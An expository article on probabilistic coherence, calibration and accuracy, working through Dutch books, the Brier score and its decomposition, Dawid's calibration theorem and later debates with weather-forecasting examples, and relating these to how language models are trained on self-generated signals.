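# Coherence and calibration in systems that revise their own beliefs

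## What do coherence, calibration and accuracy mean?

Coherence, calibration and accuracy are three standards for judging beliefs that come in degrees, such as a forecaster's 70% confidence that it will rain tomorrow. Beliefs are coherent when they are consistent with one another, calibrated when the confidence placed in them matches how often they turn out true, and accurate when they are close to the truth. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti laid the basis for the theory of coherent belief between the world wars. Meteorologists, starting with Glenn Brier in 1950, worked out how to score probability forecasts. Machine-learning researchers now apply both bodies of work to language models, which are programs that learn to predict text.

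The differences between the standards matter most for a system that revises its own beliefs. Such a system can compare its beliefs with one another, which takes only computation, or with the world, which takes a measurement or someone who knows the answer. Comparing beliefs with one another is enough to find incoherence but not to measure calibration or accuracy, which depend on what actually happened. Several recent methods train language models on signals that the models compute from their own outputs, so it now matters in practice how far comparing beliefs with one another can substitute for checking them against the world.

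### Probabilistic coherence and the Dutch book

The oldest exact sense of the word is probabilistic coherence: degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Write P(A) for the degree of belief in a statement A. The laws are:

- P(A) is never below 0.
- P(A) = 1 if A is a tautology, a statement true by its logical form alone, like "it will rain or it will not".
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

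Either a statement or its negation must be true, but not both, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Most of the examples below depend on this equation.

The classic argument for obeying the laws of probability is about betting. It assumes that a person's degree of belief in a statement is the price, in dollars, at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to her at her own prices, that together lose her money whatever happens. In a two-bet example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, a person believes S to degree 0.51 and not-S to degree 0.51. A bookmaker sells her both tickets for $1.02. Exactly one of them will pay out, so she gets $1 back and loses two cents. If her degrees of belief summed to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy both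 tickets from her instead.

This works for every violation of the laws, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's full entry on the argument shows how in each case. The entry also gives the converse theorem, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the laws. De Finetti called beliefs "coherent" if they are not open to a Dutch book, and the two theorems make his definition equivalent to the one based on the laws.

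The Dutch book argument is weaker than it looks, because the loss is sure only if somebody places and settles the bets. An incoherent person can decline to bet, and a bookmaker who reversed every bet would give her a sure gain. It seems better to read the Dutch book as a symptom of a kind of inconsistency, as Ramsey and de Finetti did, in which the person puts two different prices on what is in effect the same thing.

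Many versions of the second law require probability 1 for every logical truth, but no mechanical procedure can decide in general whether a sentence is a logical truth. A person who has no idea whether a complicated formula is a theorem might sensibly be 50% confident in it, even though this exposes her to a sure loss if the formula is a theorem. Philosophers call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that follow from what someone knows but that they have not yet computed or proved.

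The laws of probability allow many assignments. A probability of 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for dry weather is coherent, but so is 0 for rain and 1 for dry weather, even during a monsoon.

### Calibration and the Brier score

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (A. P. Dawid, 1982) gives the standard definition of calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30% occur, and likewise for his other probabilities. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, because a single forecast of 30% has no frequency to compare it with.

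Accuracy is closeness to the truth. The crude measure is the share of correct answers, which ignores how confident each answer was. The Brier score takes confidence into account. Code an outcome $y_t$ as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and let $p_t$ be the stated probability. Over N forecasts,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - y_t)^2 .$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who assigns probability 1 to everything that happens and 0 to everything that doesn't scores 0, one who does the reverse scores 1, and one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

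Why square the difference? Because the square makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability p and is wondering what number q to announce. By her own lights her expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at q = p. Scoring rules with this property, that every probability has the best expected score when judged by that same probability, are strictly proper, as BSPS's *Accuracy and Calibration*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, explains. The plain distance between p and y lacks the property. With a belief of 0.7, announcing 0.7 gives an expected distance of 0.42, while announcing 1 gives 0.30, so a forecaster under that rule does better by exaggerating.

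In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Here is the split in the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, lightly changed. Group the forecasts by the number stated. The forecaster used the value $P_k$ on $n_k$ occasions, and the event happened on a fraction $f_k$ of them. Over all occasions it happened on a fraction $\bar{o}$, the base rate. Then

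$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}} .$$

Calibration error is the gap between the probability the forecaster gave and how often the event happened when she gave it. (Meteorologists call this term "reliability", which is confusing because a large value is bad.) Resolution is how far her forecasts separate occasions when the event is likely from occasions when it is unlikely, and it has a minus sign because it improves the score. Outcome uncertainty depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it. It peaks at 0.25, when the event happens half the time.

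Siegert's note gives a more intuitive reading by comparing three sets of forecasts: the issued forecasts, a recalibrated set that replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency of the event when that probability was stated, and a set that always states the base rate. Calibration error is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the issued ones, and resolution is how much better they score than the constant base rate. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) showed that a split of this kind exists for every proper scoring rule, not only for squared error.

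Of the two terms a forecaster can influence, calibration is easier to fix than resolution. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can in principle always restore calibration but cannot add resolution. A forecaster who says 0.6 before every rainy day and 0.4 before every dry one has poor calibration and a Brier score of 0.16. But anyone with a record of her forecasts can get a perfect forecast by reading 0.6 as certain rain and 0.4 as no chance of rain. Relabelling can't do this for someone who says 0.3 every day, because the forecast is the same on rainy and dry days.

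### Three forecasters and a hundred days

Suppose a 100-day season has two kinds of day, A and B. It rains on 25 of the 50 A-days and 5 of the 50 B-days, or 30 days in total. Each morning, three forecasters each answer two separate questions, "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?"

On each day of a 100-day season, Vera gives rain a probability of 0.3. She gives dry weather a probability of 0.5 on the 50 A-days and 0.9 on the 50 B-days. Her rain forecasts are calibrated because it rains on 30 of the 100 days. Her dry forecasts are also calibrated because 25 of the A-days and 45 of the B-days stay dry. Yet she is incoherent every day, because her probabilities for rain and dry weather sum to 0.8 on A-days and 1.2 on B-days instead of 1.

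Otto always says 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for dry. His forecasts are coherent because they sum to 1, but they are badly wrong. Ruth always says 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for dry. Her forecasts are coherent and calibrated, but they do not distinguish A-days from B-days.

| Forecaster and question | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera, rain | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
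| Vera, dry | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Otto, either question | 0.25 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Ruth, either question | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The outcome uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster. Otto's calibration error is the squared gap between 0.8 and 0.3. Vera's forecasts on the dry question divide the days into two groups. Half the days in one group stay dry, and nine in ten do in the other. Both rates are 0.2 away from the overall rate of 0.7, so her resolution is 0.2 squared, or 0.04.

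Vera can be calibrated on both questions and still incoherent because calibration compares her forecasts with frequencies separately for each question. It doesn't require her rain and dry forecasts for the same day to sum to 1. It does constrain her averages over the season. Her rain forecasts average 0.3 and her dry forecasts 0.7, so her daily sums of 0.8 and 1.2 average exactly 1, even though the sum is never 1 on any single day.

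Vera also has the best Brier score of the three, averaging 0.19 over both questions against Ruth's 0.21, so an incoherent forecaster can be more accurate than a coherent one. Vera plainly has information about the kind of day but uses it for only one of the two questions. On each day, some coherent pair of forecasts would score better than hers whether or not it rained. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) proves a general form of this result. How much such a repair is worth is a separate question. The share of correct answers doesn't show the difference between Vera and Ruth. If each has to turn her dry forecasts into a yes or a no, Ruth says "dry" every day and is right on 70 days. Vera says "dry" on B-days and is right on 45 of them. On A-days her forecast is 0.5, and she is right on 25 whichever answer she gives, so her total is also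 70.

Vera, Otto and Ruth could each lose money trading $1 tickets on rain and on no rain at prices that match their forecasts. On A-days a bookmaker can buy both tickets from Vera for 80 cents, and she has to pay out $1. On B-days he can sell her both for $1.20, and she collects $1. She loses 20 cents every day, or $20 over the season. Otto is coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against him. But a bettor who has looked at the rainfall records can sell him a rain ticket each morning for 80 cents. Otto pays $80 over the season and gets $30 back, so he loses more than twice as much as Vera. Ruth is safe from anyone who knows only the base rate. Someone who can tell A-days from B-days, however, can win $20 from her over the season by buying rain tickets from her on A-days and selling them to her on B-days.

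The bookmaker can beat Vera without knowing anything about the weather, because he can work out which way to bet from her two numbers. To beat Otto or Ruth, a bettor has to know something about rain.

### Four senses of coherence

In research on language models, the word "coherence" covers at least four properties, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

Probabilistic coherence is the sense defined above. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests for it directly, by eliciting Dutch books from three language models on forecasting questions. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses another consequence of the same laws, the law of total probability. Under this law, the probability of an event must equal the average of its probabilities in each possible hidden circumstance, weighted by how probable each circumstance is. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.5 on an A-day and 0.1 on a B-day.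 To be coherent, someone who thinks today is equally likely to be either must give rain a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3.

Invariance means giving the same answer to differently worded versions of one question. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) defines coherence this way, as giving consistent outputs when the input changes but the task does not. Its main example is paraphrasing a question. When two wordings are logically equivalent, the laws of probability already require invariance, because both wordings have the same negation and each must have a probability of 1 minus that of the negation. But an invariant system can still violate those laws. For example, Vera could answer 0.3 to every phrasing of the rain question and 0.5 to every phrasing of the dry question on an A-day, and she would be invariant but still open to a Dutch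 book.

Agreement is the share of a model's sampled answers to one question that match the most common answer. It applies to language models because they usually sample their answers from a probability distribution. Ten runs of one question may give seven answers of "Paris" and three of "Lyon", an agreement of 0.7. A popular technique called self-consistency takes several such samples and returns the majority answer. Mohri and colleagues describe it as the inverse of their own aim, since it uses the variation in a model's answers and leaves the model unchanged, while they want to remove that variation through training. Agreement is not necessarily related to probabilistic coherence. A model that gives rain and dry a probability of 0.5 each on an A-day, and samples its one-word answer from those probabilities, is coherent and calibrated but has an agreement of about one half. If it answered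 "rain" every time, its agreement would be perfect, but it would still be wrong on half the A-days.

Joint predictability is a property of a whole set of answers: how probable the set is under a model when the model predicts each answer from the others. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, compute it as a chain. Take the probability of the answer $a_1$ to a question $s_1$, multiply by the probability of $a_2$ to $s_2$ given that the model has already seen $s_1$ with its answer, and go on through the list. Their coherence is the logarithm of the product:

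$$\log_2 p(a_1 \mid s_1) + \log_2 p(a_2 \mid s_2;\, s_1, a_1) + \dots$$

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 for "Did it rain all morning?" and, given that answer, a probability of 0.9 for "Were the streets wet at noon?" The set yes–yes then has a probability of 0.45 and a coherence (the base-2 logarithm of that probability) of about −1.15. The set yes–no has a probability of 0.05 and a coherence of about −4.32. Yes–yes is more coherent by the same margin whether or not it rained.

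Some papers combine different senses of coherence. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for labels that predict one another well and removes logical contradictions among them. The large-scale version trains a model on some of the labels, uses it to relabel the rest, resolves any contradictions in the new labels and repeats.

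*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) puts related questions to 21 small decision models and scores the answers against 50 laws. Some are laws of probability. For example, a model's "yes" probabilities for a question and its negation should sum to 1. The size of the violation is the distance between their sum and 1, and the model passes if this is no more than 0.05. Vera, at 0.2, would fail every day. Other laws are invariances, such as giving the same answer when the options are reordered or when different questions are sent along with the original. The overall coherence score averages over both senses of coherence.

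Feng also ran a reference model that ignores its input and spreads its probability evenly over the available answers. It scored 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, higher than all 21 real models, which scored between 56.5 and 83.9. Its accuracy was 39.8%, which is chance level, so, as in Otto's case, high coherence did not bring accuracy. The reference model scores well on coherence because an answer that never changes is trivially invariant, and because the 0.5 it gives a question and the 0.5 it gives the negation add up to 1. It does break some coherence laws. Given three options, it puts a third on each, but after two of them merge, it puts a half on the merged option, where additivity requires two thirds.

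### What makes evidence external

Feng's coherence tests can be run without correct answers, because each law relates a model's outputs only to one another. Calibration and the Brier score are measured against correct answers, so they require external evidence, which is information about the truth that does not depend on what the system already believes or outputs.

A rain gauge meets both parts of that definition. Its reading depends on the weather, and changing Vera's forecast without changing the weather would leave it the same. A coin toss is also independent of Vera's beliefs, but it has no connection with the rain. Her forecast from yesterday evening may be connected with the rain, but it is her own belief, and if she was wrong for a systematic reason, it will be wrong too. External evidence does not have to be perfect, so a gauge that sticks one day in ten still counts, even though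 it is a poor instrument.

Self-generated feedback is a training or revision signal that a system computes from its own outputs, judgements or confidence. For a language model, examples include a majority vote over its own samples and its grade for its own essay. External feedback includes the result of running a program against tests that someone else wrote, and whether a proof checker accepts a proof. A human rater who reads the model's answer before making up her mind falls somewhere between the two, because the answer may influence her label.

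The hardest case is what a model already knows. A pretrained model, one that has learned to predict a large body of text and has had no further training, contains a lot of information about the world, nearly all of which was external when the model learned it. Consulting that information later adds nothing new, but it may still improve the model's answers, much as Vera could improve her rain forecasts by looking at her own dry forecasts. Qiu and colleagues argue that when methods raise a model's accuracy without any outside labels, the supervision was already in the pretrained model.

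## Does coherence guarantee calibration, or calibration knowledge?

Otto, who gave rain a probability of 0.8 every day of a season with 30 wet days in 100, was coherent but badly calibrated, perhaps because he ignored the weather he had already seen. A theorem from 1982 shows that a coherent forecaster who learns from each outcome gives probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. That probability comes from her own beliefs, so it doesn't guarantee that she will be calibrated.

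### Dawid's theorem

The forecaster in Dawid's theorem announces each day how probable rain is on the next. The theorem assumes four things:

- She has a single probability distribution, Π, over everything she might ever observe, and it obeys the laws of probability.
- Each forecast is the probability that Π gives to rain, conditional on everything she has learned so far. She forgets nothing.
- She learns whether it rained before she makes the next forecast.
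- The addition law holds for infinite lists of mutually exclusive statements as well as for pairs. Mathematicians call this countable additivity.

To test her, pick out days by any rule that uses only information she had the day before. The rule may select every day, every day after a wet one, or every day on which her forecast is close to 0.3. After k days, let $\pi_k$ be her average forecast on the selected days so far, and $p_k$ the fraction of them on which it rained. If the rule goes on selecting days for ever, then

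$$\Pi\,(p_k - \pi_k \to 0) = 1 .$$

Selecting the days with a forecast near 0.3 gives calibration in the ordinary sense.

The proof treats each forecast as a fair bet. On a selected day, the forecaster wins 1 minus her forecast if it rains and loses the amount of her forecast if it doesn't. Her expected gain is zero by her own probabilities, because her forecast is the probability she gives to rain. Her total winnings therefore behave like a gambler's in a fair game with bounded stakes, where the average gain per bet shrinks to zero with probability 1. That average is $p_k - \pi_k$. The selection rule must not depend on the day's outcome, since selecting only dry days could make any forecaster seem to overpredict rain.

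Every probability in the proof is the forecaster's own. Otto can meet all four assumptions. Suppose he believes that each day has an independent 0.8 chance of rain. He reads the gauge every evening, but because he treats the days as independent, he forecasts 0.8 again. He is certain that in the long run 80% of days will be wet. He considers a season with 30 wet days an extraordinary fluke and remains just as confident about the next season. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane gave a more extreme example of a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. She is also coherent, even though an outcome she considers impossible will probably occur within a week.

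A miscalibrated forecaster can't coherently correct herself. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days for which she said 30%, and she gives 30% for tomorrow. She can't lower that to 20% because of her record, since the 30% is already conditional on her whole record, including the poor calibration. Lowering it would give one event two probabilities on the same information. Dawid concluded that anyone who recalibrates forecasts of this kind is incoherent.

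This result troubled him. He was persuaded by the principle, which Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that nothing genuinely possible should get probability 0, and long-run miscalibration is plainly possible. He advised a forecaster to treat her own distribution like a statistical program for medical diagnosis, using it while it seems to work and modifying or discarding it when its predictions clash with the record. He admitted that doing this is incoherent and isn't guaranteed to improve her forecasts. Kadane objected that no finite run of weather can prove miscalibration in the limit, and that the forecaster's distribution already includes a planned response to any run she might see. The objection is correct, but it doesn't give Otto a way to find out that he is wrong.

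### When beliefs merge with the truth

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two probability distributions over the same future, P and Q, come to agree as both are updated on the same data, provided that P gives a positive probability to every event that Q does. With Q-probability 1, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. Now let Q be the true chances of the weather and P a forecaster's prior, meaning her beliefs before any data. Her probabilities for future weather will approach the true chances given the same data, provided that her prior does not rule out anything the true chances allow.

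Without the proviso, learning does not help. Suppose the daily chance of rain is 0.7, but a forecaster is sure that it is either 0.2 or 0.4 and considers the two equally likely. Each wet day doubles the odds in favour of 0.4, and each dry day multiplies them by 0.75. After 100 days, 70 of them wet, the odds are about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for 0.4. She has been coherent throughout and has learned from every outcome, but she will keep forecasting a 0.4 chance of rain while it rains on 70% of days.

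A more open prior does better. In one of Dawid's examples the forecaster, here called Iris, also believes that each day has the same fixed chance of rain, independently of the others, but spreads her belief evenly over all chances from 0 to 1. After n days, r of them wet, she gives rain tomorrow a probability of

$$\frac{r+1}{n+2}.$$

If the days really are independent with a fixed chance, her forecasts approach it, whatever it is. (Strictly, Iris fails Blackwell and Dubins's condition, because she gives probability 0 to any exact value such as 0.7. Her forecasts for tomorrow still converge to the true chance, though her beliefs about the infinite future do not.)

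Iris still rules out many possibilities. If rain is more likely after a wet day than after a dry one, her forecasts settle at the overall rate of rain and look calibrated, but they are too low on days that follow a wet day.

### Can a coherent forecaster expect to fail?

Belot (2013) criticizes Bayesians, who start from a prior and change their beliefs only by conditioning on what they learn. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), he argues that every prior rules something out, and that the theory of coherent belief forbids Bayesians to admit this about their own priors.

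Suppose a forecaster states every day how probable it is that the whole infinite record of wet and dry days is periodic, repeating one block of weather for ever. Belot calls her open-minded if, after any finite record, some further data would bring her probability up to at least a half and other data would bring it below. If she is open-minded, an adversary who controls the weather can keep her from ever settling on an answer by alternating between days that bring her probability up to at least a half and days that bring it back below. If she isn't, some finite record fixes her answer for good, and the adversary can make that answer wrong, because any finite record can be continued so that the whole is periodic or so that it isn't.

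Belot shows that open-minded Bayesians fail in this way on "typical" sequences, a notion from topology that can be explained with a game. Two players take turns extending a sequence by a finite run of any length. Failure is typical if the second player can force it whatever the first player does. She can force it here by pushing the Bayesian's probability above and then below a half on each of her turns. Yet every Bayesian gives probability 0 to the set of sequences on which that Bayesian fails. Belot grants that non-Bayesian methods also fail on typical sequences. He objects that a Bayesian can't choose a prior for being well suited to the problem and also think there is some chance that it will fail.

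*Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity* recounts an earlier objection by Clark Glymour and John Earman that convergence theorems describe only what Bayesians believe will happen to their opinions. Belot goes further and treats that belief itself as a defect.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies to Belot by giving up countable additivity. In a lottery with one ticket for every whole number and no ticket favoured, each ticket must have probability 0, since any equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1. Yet some ticket is sure to win. These beliefs violate countable additivity but satisfy finite additivity, which is enough to protect a person from any finite Dutch book. A Bayesian who accepts only finite additivity can give a positive probability to never reaching the truth, so Belot's argument does not apply to her.

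For Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, the trouble comes from taking the infinite limit too literally. Put convergence in the setting of a large but finite number of observations, he argues, and most of Belot's worry goes away. How much humility this leaves can be calculated for calibration. Over N forecasts, a coherent forecaster's probability that her average forecast and the actual frequency differ by more than ε is at most

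$$\frac{1}{4N\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 forecasts and a gap of 0.05, the bound is 1%, so she can admit that she may fail, but she can't give failure a higher probability than that. The bound needs only finite additivity, so it also applies to Elga's humble Bayesian. The 1% is still computed from her own beliefs, and the same bound applies to Otto.

In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) reply by changing what modesty should mean. They ask whether rival opinions respond to new facts in a way that can resolve their disputes, and use Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to say when this will happen. Huttegger and Walsh, with Francesca Zaffora Blando, show that for a Bayesian with a computable prior, convergence is guaranteed on exactly the algorithmically random data streams, roughly those without any pattern that a computer program could use to beat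 the prior. This helps explain the failures, but real weather may well contain patterns that a given prior does not capture.

### An adversary who reads the forecasts

Dawid had left open whether some coherent prior might be calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none is. In his example, the true chance of rain depends on the forecast. After a forecast x, the chance is x + ½ if x is at most ½, and 1 − x if x is larger. A forecast of 0.3 then produces a chance of 0.8, and a forecast of 0.8 produces a chance of 0.2. No forecast equals the chance it produces, so if a forecaster keeps using any one value, rain will follow it at a different rate.

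Belot makes the same point with a cruder adversary in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, crediting the result to Oakes and Dawid. The adversary makes it rain on every day when the forecast is below 0.5 and on no other day. Each forecast therefore misses by at least 0.5, and the Brier score is 0.25 or worse. The argument doesn't depend on whether the forecaster is coherent, so it applies to every fixed rule for turning past data into a forecast.

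Iris shows how ordinary the resulting weather can look. Her first forecast is 1/2, so the adversary keeps the day dry. Her next is 1/3, and it rains. Then she says 1/2 again and it stays dry, and then 2/5 and it rains. With rain coded as 1, the adversary's sequence against her is

$$0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, \dots$$

Whether Iris counts as calibrated on this sequence depends on how finely the examiner sorts her forecasts. Her forecasts approach 0.5 and half the days are wet, so she passes a test that groups together all forecasts near 0.5. If the examiner separates forecasts below 0.5 from the rest, she fails completely, because every day in one group is wet and every day in the other is dry. Dawid's theorem also covers this finer test, so Iris was certain she would pass it. Belot shows that every forecasting rule fails this high–low test on sequences that are typical in the sense of the two-player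 game.

### Calibration without knowledge

The adversary has to know which side of 0.5 the forecast falls on. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), prevented this by letting the forecaster pick her forecast at random. The adversary may know her method, her record and the probability she assigns to picking each forecast, but he must choose the weather before she draws. Under these rules she can get her long-run calibration error as close to zero as she likes, whatever he does. Belot notes that randomising gains her nothing if the adversary can wait for the draw.

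A simplified method, close to one Foster published the following year, shows how. She allows herself only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and keeps a tally for each. The tally for 0.4 is the number of wet days among those on which she said 0.4, minus 0.4 times the number of those days. The tally for 0 can't be negative, because the expected number of wet days is zero, and the tally for 1 can't be positive, because every day is expected to be wet. So there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one's tally is zero or positive and the higher one's is zero or negative. She chooses at random between those two, weighting each by the size of the other's tally.

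Suppose that the tally is +6 at 0.4 and −3 at 0.5. She says 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3. Rain would make the tally at 0.4 worse and the one at 0.5 better, and a dry day would do the reverse. Measure how bad her record is by the sum of the squared tallies. Apart from a term of at most 1, which doesn't grow with the tallies, its expected change is

$$\text{rain: } 2\left[6 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot 0.6 - 3 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdot 0.5\right] = 0.4,$$

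$$\text{dry: } 2\left[-6 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot 0.4 + 3 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdot 0.5\right] = 0.4.$$

The adversary's choice makes no difference. The remaining calibration error comes from the gap between 0.4 and 0.5, and it shrinks if she uses more finely spaced forecasts.

This forecaster has no barometer and no theory of the weather, only a record of her own forecasts and what followed them. Passing a calibration test is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster understands the process she is forecasting. Passing still has some value, because a forecaster with no calibration error has a Brier score at least as good as someone who announces the base rate every day, though it may be no better.

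Suppose dry and wet days alternate, recorded as 0, 1, 0, 1. A forecaster who always gives rain a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half the days are wet, and her Brier score is 0.25. A forecaster who has noticed the pattern and forecasts 0 and 1 in turn is also perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is 0. The two differ only in resolution, which is 0 for the constant forecasts and 0.25 for the alternating ones.

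### Calibration within groups

One way to narrow this gap is to require calibration within many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced this requirement, called multicalibration, in 2018. Their concern was fairness, because a predictor of loan repayment can be calibrated over a whole population and badly wrong about a minority within it. Given a collection of groups, which may overlap, a predictor is multicalibrated if, within every group and for every value v it assigns there, the event happens to about a fraction v of the members who received that value.

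If the groups are odd days and even days, the constant forecast of 0.5 now fails, because no odd day in the alternating sequence is wet and every even day is. The standard way to reach multicalibration is to find a group and a stated value where forecast and frequency differ, move those forecasts by the difference, and repeat. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of cases it affects times the square of the gap. Here the score starts at 0.25. Moving the forecasts for odd days from 0.5 to 0 lowers it by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and moving the forecasts for even days to 1 lowers it by another 0.125, to 0. Because the score can't fall below 0, the procedure must end after a limited number of corrections if it ignores gaps and groups below some minimum size.

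What multicalibration achieves depends on which groups are chosen. Suppose it rains every third day. One third of odd days and one third of even days are wet, so a constant forecast of 1/3 is calibrated on both groups, with a Brier score of 0.22. A forecaster who noticed the three-day cycle would score 0.

Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, had already considered a very demanding version, which requires calibration on every set of days that a computable rule could pick out in advance. Any two forecasters who meet this standard on the same sequence must agree in the limit. Dawid proposed treating the values they agree on as the objective probabilities for that sequence, relative to the information the forecasters use. A forecaster with only a calendar and one with a radar may therefore arrive at different objective probabilities. Calibration this strict does amount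 to knowledge of everything that a computable rule could extract from the available information. No deterministic method meets the standard on every sequence, since the adversary can make any such method fail the high–low test. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a forecaster who randomises can pass a countable infinity of such tests with no prior knowledge of the process. If the tests include odd and even days, she will learn the pattern of the alternating sequence from the outcomes and come to forecast it almost perfectly.

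### Is calibration worth aiming at?

Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that calibration is a bad norm. Part of his argument is that, by Dawid's theorem, every coherent forecaster who gets feedback is already sure she will be calibrated in the long run, so the prospect of calibration gives her no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. This seems right about a forecaster choosing a prior in advance, but someone else can still look at Otto's record after the season and conclude that his forecasts are too high.

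He also warned against using people's calibration curves to correct their probabilities without asking how the questions are related. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 to rain on the same day in each of fifty villages in one valley. Either nearly all of them get rain or nearly none do, so the frequency is near 1 or near 0, and either result gives little evidence about whether 0.7 was a sensible probability.

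His remaining objection is the most practical. Over a short run, a calibration score rewards forecasters for announcing something other than what they believe. Suppose that in the season with two kinds of day, each A-day has an independent 0.5 chance of rain and each B-day a 0.1 chance. A forecaster who knows these chances and announces them splits her record into two groups of 50 days, and each group's frequency will differ somewhat from her forecast by luck. Her expected calibration error is 0.0034. If she instead says 0.3 every day, all 100 days form a single group, luck has less effect on the frequency, and her expected error falls to 0.0017. The Brier score gives her no such incentive to hide what she knows, since her expected score is 0.17 if she is honest and 0.21 if she says 0.3 every day.

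## How much accuracy does removing inconsistencies buy?

Vera's forecasts for rain and dry weather sum to 0.8 on A-days and 1.2 on B-days. Anyone can correct this without observing the weather, by moving each pair to the nearest pair that sums to 1. On A-days her 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.4 and 0.6, and on B-days her 0.3 and 0.9 become 0.2 and 0.8. This lowers her total error slightly, whether or not it rains.

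We can see this on an A-day by adding the squared errors on the two questions. If it rains, Vera's total is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74, and the corrected total is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. If it stays dry, her total is 0.34 and the corrected total is 0.32. The error falls by 0.02 either way, which is also the squared distance her forecasts moved, 0.1² + 0.1².

### Why the nearest repair always helps

De Finetti proved that, for any finite list of statements, moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones lowers the total squared error in every possible outcome. The error falls by at least the squared distance moved. If q is the forecaster's list of probabilities, p is the nearest coherent list, and v is the truth, coded as 1s and 0s, then the total squared error of q is |v − q|², the squared distance between v and q, and the squared distance moved is |q − p|².

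1. The coherent lists are exactly the weighted averages of the possible truths. For rain and dry weather the possible truths are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their weighted averages are the pairs that sum to 1. A straight line between two coherent lists therefore never leaves the coherent set.

2. Start at p and go a fraction t of the way towards v. The new list is still coherent, so it can't be closer to q than p is:

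$$|q-p|^2 \le |q-p|^2 - 2t\,(q-p)\cdot(v-p) + t^2|v-p|^2 .$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Cancelling and dividing by t leaves 2(q − p)·(v − p) ≤ t|v − p|². This holds for every t, however small, so (q − p)·(v − p) can't be positive. This means the lines from p to q and from p to v meet at a right angle or a wider one.

3. Expanding the error of the original forecasts gives

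$$|v-q|^2 = |v-p|^2 + |q-p|^2 - 2(q-p)\cdot(v-p) \;\ge\; |v-p|^2 + |q-p|^2 .$$

The last line is Pythagoras's theorem with "at least" in place of "equals". In Vera's case the angle is a right angle, so the error falls by exactly the squared distance, but in other cases it can fall by more. Suppose someone gives "rain" a probability of 0.3 and "rain and wind" a probability of 0.5, which is incoherent because the second can't happen without the first. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.4 for both, at a squared distance of 0.02. Changing to them reduces the total error by 0.02 if it stays dry or rains with wind, and by 0.22 if it rains without wind.

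If a forecaster is coherent, no rival list of forecasts can have a lower squared error than hers in every outcome. Such a list would also have a lower expected squared error under her probabilities, but her own forecasts already have the lowest.

De Finetti defined coherence in two ways, one using bets and the other using squared error. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that both definitions pick out the same forecasts. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used the idea to defend obeying the laws of probability on grounds of accuracy rather than money. He argued that incoherent beliefs are dominated, meaning that some coherent rival is closer to the truth in every outcome, on any measure of inaccuracy that meets certain conditions. Predd and colleagues proved the result for a broad class of proper scoring rules. Each rule measures distance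 differently, so the nearest coherent forecasts depend on the rule, but *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) notes that they still score better than the incoherent ones whatever happens.

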